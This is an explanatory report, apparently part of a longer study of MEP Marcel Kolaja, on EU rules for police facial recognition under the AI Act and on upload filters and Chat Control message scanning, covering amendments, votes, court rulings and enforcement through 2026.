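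The Commission's proposal of April 2021 prohibited real-time identification by the police in public places, except when searching for victims of crime, preventing terrorism or serious threats to life, or identifying suspects in 32 categories of offence. In June 2022 Kolaja tabled eight amendments on this in the lead committees, numbered between 449 and 551. According to Parltrack, amendment 470 replaced the three exceptions with one sentence saying that remote biometric identification "should therefore be prohibited". Three others appear to delete the recitals on conditions, judicial approval and national laws, which a complete ban would make unnecessary. Amendment 551 reclassified both live and recorded identification from high-risk to prohibited.

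Amendment 449 explains why he included recordings. Cameras already store large amounts of footage, so searching it would be a "surveillance time machine" that could show where people had been and whom they had met long before anyone suspected them. This seems right, and recordings are in one respect more dangerous than live surveillance, because a government can decide whom to look for after a protest has taken place.

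All eight amendments concern recitals, so they could not have created a ban on their own. The change to Article 5 had to come from other members. EDRi's *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban* (2022) counts 24 members who tabled a full ban, some of them on behalf of their whole political group, and 18 who wanted to ban only live identification, without exceptions. Only three wanted to treat the technology as high-risk instead. EDRi was campaigning for the ban, but its count is consistent with the later votes. The lead committees adopted their report in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, and Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions.

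Parliament's position differed slightly from Kolaja's. It banned live identification by anyone, but Pingen (2023) notes in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* that the police could still search recordings to prosecute serious crimes if a judge agreed. In the December 2023 trilogue, the member states insisted on exceptions for live identification too, and Parliament gave way.

| Text | Live identification in public | Identification from recordings |
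|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal (2021) | Banned for police, with three exceptions | High-risk |
| Kolaja's amendments (2022) | Banned | Banned |
| Parliament's position (2023) | Banned | Banned, except for serious crimes with a judge's approval |
| AI Act (2024) | Banned for police, with three exceptions | High-risk, with extra rules for police |

### What the final Act allows

Article 5 prohibits the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

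- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable;
- locating or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

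Annex II has sixteen entries, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery, environmental crime and sabotage. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and must limit the time, the place and the people concerned. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, though in an emergency they can register it afterwards.

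Each use needs prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In a justified emergency the police may start without it, but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. The police must also notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use. They may use the technology only if their country has passed a law that allows it, and a country may set stricter rules than the Act or permit no use.

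The rules for recordings are looser. Police who use biometric identification on recordings to search for a suspect or a convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person, but it sets no minimum seriousness for the crime. For both live and recorded identification, nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based only on the system's output.

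### Did the Act "explicitly legalise" surveillance?

The Pirates opposed the Act in both votes of early 2024. When the lead committees approved it in February, Kolaja said national governments had managed to "cripple" it (Patrick Breyer's *Pirates don't support flawed AI Act*). He still welcomed the ban on social scoring and the rules on e-proctoring, for which he took credit. In March he said the negatives outweighed the positives. He argued that the Act should have banned an "Orwellian tool", but instead "it explicitly legalises it" (Patrick Breyer's *Pirates*). Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

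As a statement of law, this goes too far. The Act gives no police force permission to use live facial recognition, and the ban is complete in any country that has no law allowing it. Before the Act, EU law had no specific ban, only data protection rules that police forces interpreted in different ways. Kolaja also blamed national governments for inserting the section, but the three exceptions come from the Commission's proposal. The final version is mostly narrower. It has a shorter list of crimes, covers only offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three in the proposal, and sets a deadline for emergency requests. The terrorism exception became wider, because a foreseeable attack need not be imminent.

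His political argument was stronger. EDRi wrote that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live public facial recognition, and a government that wants to allow it can now copy the conditions from an EU law. In the same statement, Kolaja said that the section "de facto creates a legal framework", which is more accurate. His German colleague Patrick Breyer went further, saying that the police could place any public space under permanent surveillance because more than 6,000 people were wanted on European arrest warrants for the listed offences. That depends on whether judges accept a long list of wanted people as a targeted search.

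### Enforcement since 2025

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and penalties since August 2025, although each country decides whether to fine its own public authorities. The Commission published guidelines in February 2025 that help to distinguish live from recorded identification. The Act treats identification as real-time if it happens without a significant delay, and under the guidelines a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place. The police can therefore avoid the ban by waiting until then.

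In March 2025 Hungary's parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and extended police facial recognition to all minor offences, including attendance at a banned march. Civil-liberties groups argued that this broke the AI Act. But if the police compare photographs with a database after the march, they are using post identification, for which the Act requires only a link to some offence. This is close to what Kolaja had feared, and he had wanted the ban to cover such recordings.

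In his own country, the Act at first had the opposite effect to the one he predicted. Police had used live facial recognition at Prague airport since 2018, according to *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras*, an article for EDRi by the Czech digital-rights group Iuridicum Remedium (IuRe). IuRe had complained to the data protection authority, which inspected the system for almost four years and found that the police had violated data protection law. The police switched the system off in August 2025, six months after the ban took effect. Radio Prague International's *Prague Airport halts facial recognition over EU AI rules* reports that they cited the new need for a judge's approval. passport.news' *Prague Airport Halts Facial Recognition System* credits the cameras with identifying 155 fugitives since 2019. That is some evidence of a benefit, but it does not show how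 many of them the passport check would have caught anyway.

The judge's approval came within months. The High Court in Prague found that the public interest in identifying criminals at a busy airport outweighed the intrusion, and that ordinary cameras, border checks and extra guards could not replace the system. danovky.cz's *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court* calls this the first practical application of Article 5. The court considered it essential that the cameras would be only at busy points, not in rest or shopping areas. The permit can last up to twelve months, and the system stores data for 90 days, according to Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026). In February 2026 the police said the system was still off and they were preparing to restart it.

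The decision supports Breyer's reading more than the drafters' assurances. EDRi had hoped that the words "confirm the identity" would prevent the police from scanning a crowd for anyone on a list. The Prague court approved a system that compares everyone who passes with a police database, for months at a time. A judge examined the system, as supporters had promised, but it looks more like routine surveillance than an emergency search for one person. IuRe expects the airport rules to spread to other public places.

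Italy has also passed rules on facial recognition. Magenta (2026) reports in *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* that the EU warned the government in July 2026 that its plans conflicted with the AI Act. On 4 August the cabinet approved a decree with checks by both a prosecutor and a judge. According to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026), cameras in squares, stadiums and marches may record people, but the police can apply facial recognition only after a crime and must delete the images after seven days. Those limits concern recordings, and it is not clear how far they apply to live facial recognition, which McConvey (2026) reported on 1 October had begun, in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*.

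The rules for recordings will probably take effect much later. They are among the high-risk duties, which the Digital Omnibus postponed to December 2027, and Cooley gives August 2030 for high-risk systems meant for public authorities. Czech police have used a tool of this kind since August 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Czech data protection authorities question police use of facial recognition*. It compares pictures of unknown people with about 20 million photographs from identity cards and passports. Police say they use it to identify the dead, among other things, but IuRe points out that it could also identify demonstrators.

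Article 5's ban on live identification does not cover private companies, though data protection law still applies to them. Trojánek (2026) reports in *Kamer analyzujících obličeje v Česku přibývá* that the Czech festival Beats for Love now uses facial recognition on visitors to prevent ticket fraud, and that the Traficon chain scans customers' faces to target advertising. IuRe thinks both may be illegal. Kolaja's ban would have covered the festival if it identifies people without their taking part. It might not have covered the shops, because a shop can target advertising by a customer's apparent age or sex without identifying anyone.

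## Upload filters, platform algorithms and the scanning of private messages

Kolaja objected to automated checks on files and messages for much the same reason he objected to face recognition in the street. Both involve checking everyone to find a few people. An upload filter automatically checks material when a user posts it and can block it. Critics use the name Chat Control for EU rules that permit, or would require, scanning private messages for child sexual abuse material.

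### How the software finds forbidden material

The simplest technique compares a file with a list of known files. The software turns each file into a short string of numbers, called a hash. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing one pixel changes the whole string, so a filter would miss a resized copy. Filters therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when the pictures look similar, and report a match if two hashes are close enough. Microsoft's PhotoDNA does this for abuse images, and YouTube's Content ID does something comparable for music and film.

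Matching reliably finds copies of listed material, even slightly altered ones, but it can't detect new images or determine why someone posted a copy. A critic who quotes thirty seconds of a film triggers the same match as someone who uploads the film in pieces, though EU law protects the critic. Motive matters even with abuse images, which are illegal to share whatever the reason. Facebook examined 150 accounts it had reported in 2020 and early 2021, and estimated that more than three quarters of the users had not intended to harm a child. Many seemed to have shared the material out of outrage or as a bad joke.

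To find unknown material, a company trains a classifier on labelled examples to estimate how likely a new file is to belong to the forbidden category. This catches new pictures but makes more mistakes. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed an infection on his small son's groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. Classifiers also search text for grooming, in which an adult tries to win a child's trust in order to abuse the child, and must infer ages and intentions from a conversation. Language models have become much better at recognising jokes and quotations since then, but a file often doesn't show whether the uploader has a licence, or whether the person in the picture is 17 or 18.

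Neither technique works on a provider's servers if the messages have end-to-end encryption, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. Client-side scanning gets around this by checking the message on the user's phone before the app encrypts it. It makes the same errors, and the phone now contains a search tool whose list the owner can't inspect and a government might want to extend. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net community, 2026) cites a 2021 paper in which security researchers described client-side scanning as bulk interception spread across every device. Apple announced such a system for iCloud photos in August 2021. Within weeks, researchers had extracted its matching program and made unrelated pictures that produced identical hashes. Apple dropped the plan the following year.

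### Copyright filters and terrorist content

Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for users' infringing uploads unless they make their best efforts to get licences and keep out works that the owners have identified. A platform with millions of uploads can hardly comply without filters, though the article doesn't mention them. Parliament adopted the directive in March 2019, before Kolaja's election, so he never voted on it and could only promise to undo it. Julia Reda, a German Pirate who was a member until 2019, fought it in Parliament. She had already warned in Greens/EFA's *Automatic filters are not the solution* that filtering would block legitimate content.

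In *The digital prior restraints*, Vargas (2025) names copyright holders and governments fighting terrorism among those who pushed for filters. Critics reply that a filter is a prior restraint because it blocks speech before publication, without a court having found it unlawful.

Kolaja could first act on this in 2020, when Parliament was preparing resolutions asking the Commission to propose the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on online platforms. Parltrack's *22 Shadow opinions of Marcel KOLAJA* lists him as shadow rapporteur for two opinions on these resolutions that July, one in IMCO and one in the Culture Committee. In amendments to each resolution, he asked that the Act prohibit governments from imposing automated content controls on platforms (Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2020/2019(INL)* and *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2020/2018(INL)*).

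He argued that upload filtering broke the EU's ban on general monitoring, under which no government may oblige a platform to watch everything its users post. He cited the 2018 directive on audiovisual media, which prohibits filtering that violates the ban but does not establish that all filtering does. In April 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld Article 17 against a challenge from Poland. But the court also held that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression, which is close to Kolaja's practical complaint.

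The terrorist-content regulation of 2021 requires platforms to remove material within one hour of an order from a national authority. In his 2020 amendments on the DSA, Kolaja called a one-hour limit unfeasible, especially for smaller companies. A forum run by volunteers, for example, is unlikely to have someone available at all hours. Breyer negotiated the regulation for the Greens/EFA group. Parliament let the final text pass without a vote, so there is no record of individual members' positions on it. The regulation bars authorities from requiring platforms to use automated tools, but the deadline gives companies a reason to use them anyway. These tools can also remove legitimate material. In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos and removed thousands that documented the war in Syria.

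### What Kolaja wanted from the Digital Services Act

The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, and Kolaja became shadow rapporteur for the Culture Committee's opinion on it. Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2020/0361(COD)* lists 208 amendments under his name. The wording may not all be his own, because members often submit shared texts and Breyer was drafting the Civil Liberties Committee's opinion on the same bill.

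The amendments opposed a duty to use upload filters. In amendment 194, Kolaja also wanted platforms not to use them voluntarily, except against spam. He argued that automated tools could not recognise when context made something legal. He added that human checks would not fully solve this, especially if platforms outsourced them to staff without enough independence or training.

Amendment 274 would have deleted the article that lets platforms look for illegal material on their own initiative without losing their protection from liability for users' posts. Without it, a platform that searched might have faced more legal risk than one that didn't. This would have discouraged filters, but also careful human moderation. Amendment 188 would have kept reported content online while a court assessed it, unless it was manifestly illegal. This would have helped satirists, but also people who spread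 plausible lies about others.

In 2020 he asked for a right to opt in to recommender systems and proposed leaving the general rules on algorithms to a future AI law. In 2021 he wanted the largest platforms to offer options without profiling and to let users choose another company's recommender. The rules on recommenders ended up in the DSA.

| Subject | Kolaja's amendments (2020–2021) | Digital Services Act (2022) |
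|---|---|---|
| General monitoring | No duty | No duty |
| Automated tools | No duty to use them; no upload filters | Voluntary filters allowed |
| Platforms' own searches | Remove the liability protection | Protection kept |
| Encryption | Explicit protection | No explicit protection |
| Removal of posts | Human review, reasons and appeal | Reasons, and an appeal that software alone may not decide |
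| Recommendations | Opt-in; choice of outside systems | Main parameters disclosed; largest platforms must offer an option without profiling |

Breyer called the results disappointing in *Digital Services Act DSA (Archive)*. The Pirates kept the ban on general monitoring, which the Commission had proposed to keep anyway, and users gained better procedures, though these may not work well. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026) cites tests by the German organisation HateAid, in which 24 per cent of internal complaints succeeded in 2024 but only 7.2 per cent in 2025. HateAid was trying to get illegal posts removed, so its figures suggest that platforms remove too little, whereas Kolaja worried that they remove too much.

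### The temporary rule of 2021

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. In December 2020 its rules began to cover messaging and webmail services, and companies that had scanned messages for years lacked a legal basis for doing so. Facebook stopped scanning in the EU. Over the next 18 weeks NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse, received 58 per cent fewer reports concerning the EU.

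Parliament approved a temporary exemption in July 2021 by 537 votes to 133, with 24 abstentions. It let providers scan for abuse material voluntarily. In April 2024 Parliament extended the exemption to April 2026 by 469 votes to 112, with 37 abstentions. These totals do not show how Kolaja voted.

Breyer led the Pirates' work on the file, and most of the arguments below are his. Kolaja commented in one of Breyer's press releases against an extension. He also told CNN Prima NEWS that the police could fight abuse by means other than checking automatically reported messages. His example was *V síti* (*Caught in the Net*), a 2020 Czech documentary in which three adult actresses posed as twelve-year-old girls online and 2,458 men contacted them in ten days.

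The film is a good argument for undercover work against grooming, where text classifiers are weakest. Undercover work is less helpful against people who exchange known pictures and never write to a child. The film also shows how many suspects there are, too many for the police to pursue each one with an undercover actress.

### The 2022 proposal and the case for scanning

In May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law with mandatory detection orders. An authority that found a significant risk of abuse on a service could ask a court or an independent body to order the provider to scan. An order could cover known images, new images and grooming, and could apply to encrypted services. Even an order approved by a judge could have covered every user of the service.

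The Commission said that companies had reported 85 million pictures and videos worldwide in 2021, a figure that includes many copies of the same files. Facebook found that copies of six videos made up more than half of what it reported over two months in 2020. Copies still cause harm, since the child in them may live for decades knowing that strangers are passing them around. The Commission also argued that voluntary scanning depended too much on a few companies, because one company had sent up to 95 per cent of the reports in 2020.

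Child-protection organisations also make a narrower technical case. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles lists of known abuse images, wrote in November 2025 that matching images against such lists was effective, already in use and protective of privacy. A coalition of child-rights advocates quoted by Eurochild wanted a permanent legal basis that also covered grooming. According to the anoni.net community, Spain told other governments in November 2026 that its civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. This shows that the material is easy to find, but the finding is weak support for searching private chats because TikTok is mostly public.

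### False reports, encryption and warrants

Breyer, in *Chat Control*, replies that many of the reports scanning produces are useless to the police. He cites Germany's federal police, who found about half of the reports irrelevant under criminal law, and the Swiss police, who put the share at 80 per cent. He also quotes the former commissioner Ylva Johansson, who proposed the law, admitting that 75 per cent of reports were not good enough for the police to work with. The Commission expected mandatory scanning to increase reports by 354 per cent.

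These figures do not measure the software's error rate. A report can be irrelevant because the picture is legal in Germany but not in the United States, or unusable because the company left out the details needed to trace the sender. If half of the German reports are irrelevant, the other half, tens of thousands a year, may concern real offences. Breyer has better evidence in the Commission's own 2025 report on the temporary rule, which by his account found no proven link between scanning and convictions or rescued children. The lack of proof doesn't mean scanning fails, but after four years its supporters should have been able to show more evidence that it works.

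The Pirates point out that client-side scanning reads messages before they are encrypted. Markéta Gregorová, the Czech Pirate who now negotiates the law for Greens/EFA, adds in an analysis by ISTAR that a scanner officially limited to pictures, videos and links must also read the text to find the links. Breyer expects offenders to move to services that don't scan. Some would, but many people convicted of such offences were caught on ordinary platforms, so not all offenders are that careful.

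In *Stand against Chat Control*, published in July 2026, the European Pirates say that parents and guardians should have the main responsibility for protecting children online. This is a much weaker argument, because it doesn't help a child whose parent is the abuser. Kolaja had left the Czech party by then, so this should not count as his view.

Parliament's position of November 2023 came close to what Breyer wanted. The Civil Liberties Committee adopted it by 51 votes to 2, with one abstention, and it became Parliament's mandate without a plenary vote. Scanning would have required a judge's order, issued only as a last resort and for a limited time, and could have targeted only people or groups reasonably suspected of a link to abuse material. The position excluded end-to-end encrypted services and searches for grooming. It would also have required safer default settings, and an EU centre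 would have searched the public internet for known material.

This is compatible with Kolaja's stand on facial recognition, where he rejected exceptions even with a judge's approval. A judge can order a search of only one suspect's account, whereas a live camera has to scan every passer-by to find one person.

### The votes and negotiations of 2026

The Council gave up mandatory scanning in late 2025 but wanted to make voluntary scanning permanent, and talks with Parliament began that December. EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) recounts how, on 26 March 2026, Parliament rejected an extension of the temporary exemption that allowed voluntary scanning. The exemption lapsed in early April, though Breyer writes that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue to scan.

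The Council then adopted a position on reviving the rule, and in July Parliament agreed to an urgent vote by 331 to 304, with 11 abstentions (Greens/EFA's *ChatControl*). Under this procedure, rejecting or amending the text took an absolute majority of all members, 361 votes. On 9 July, members voted 314 to 276 in favour of rejection, which was too few, so the text survived. *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0* (Breyer, 2026) reports these totals and says that 322 members, also too few, backed limiting scanning to suspects identified by the judiciary.

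An amendment to exempt encrypted communications did reach the threshold. In Greens/EFA's *ChatControl return a dangerous precedent for democracy and privacy*, Gregorová called the day "a bittersweet victory", while Breyer thought the exemption symbolic because providers did not scan such messages anyway. The renewed rule, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, is valid until 3 April 2028. According to Leibniz-HBI's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control*, it allows companies to search messages for known images and videos and to analyse text for signs of planned abuse, but exempts audio.

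The permanent law is still under negotiation. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that a sixth trilogue ended on 29 September without agreement on private chats. Parliament insists on targeted searches with a judge's approval. At least nine governments want providers to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming without suspicion, and France and Hungary treat the inclusion of grooming as non-negotiable. In November the Irish presidency of the Council was apparently considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). The presidency denied having contacted the leaders of the political groups.

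The three EU institutions had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted communications from scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked Irish proposal that would delete the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

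The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next trilogue is due on 8 December. A compromise under discussion would let providers voluntarily scan everyone's messages and would also include broader detection orders. Parliament had asked for detection orders to limit scanning, but the compromise would leave out those limits. If the talks fail, providers can continue to scan under the temporary rule until April 2028.
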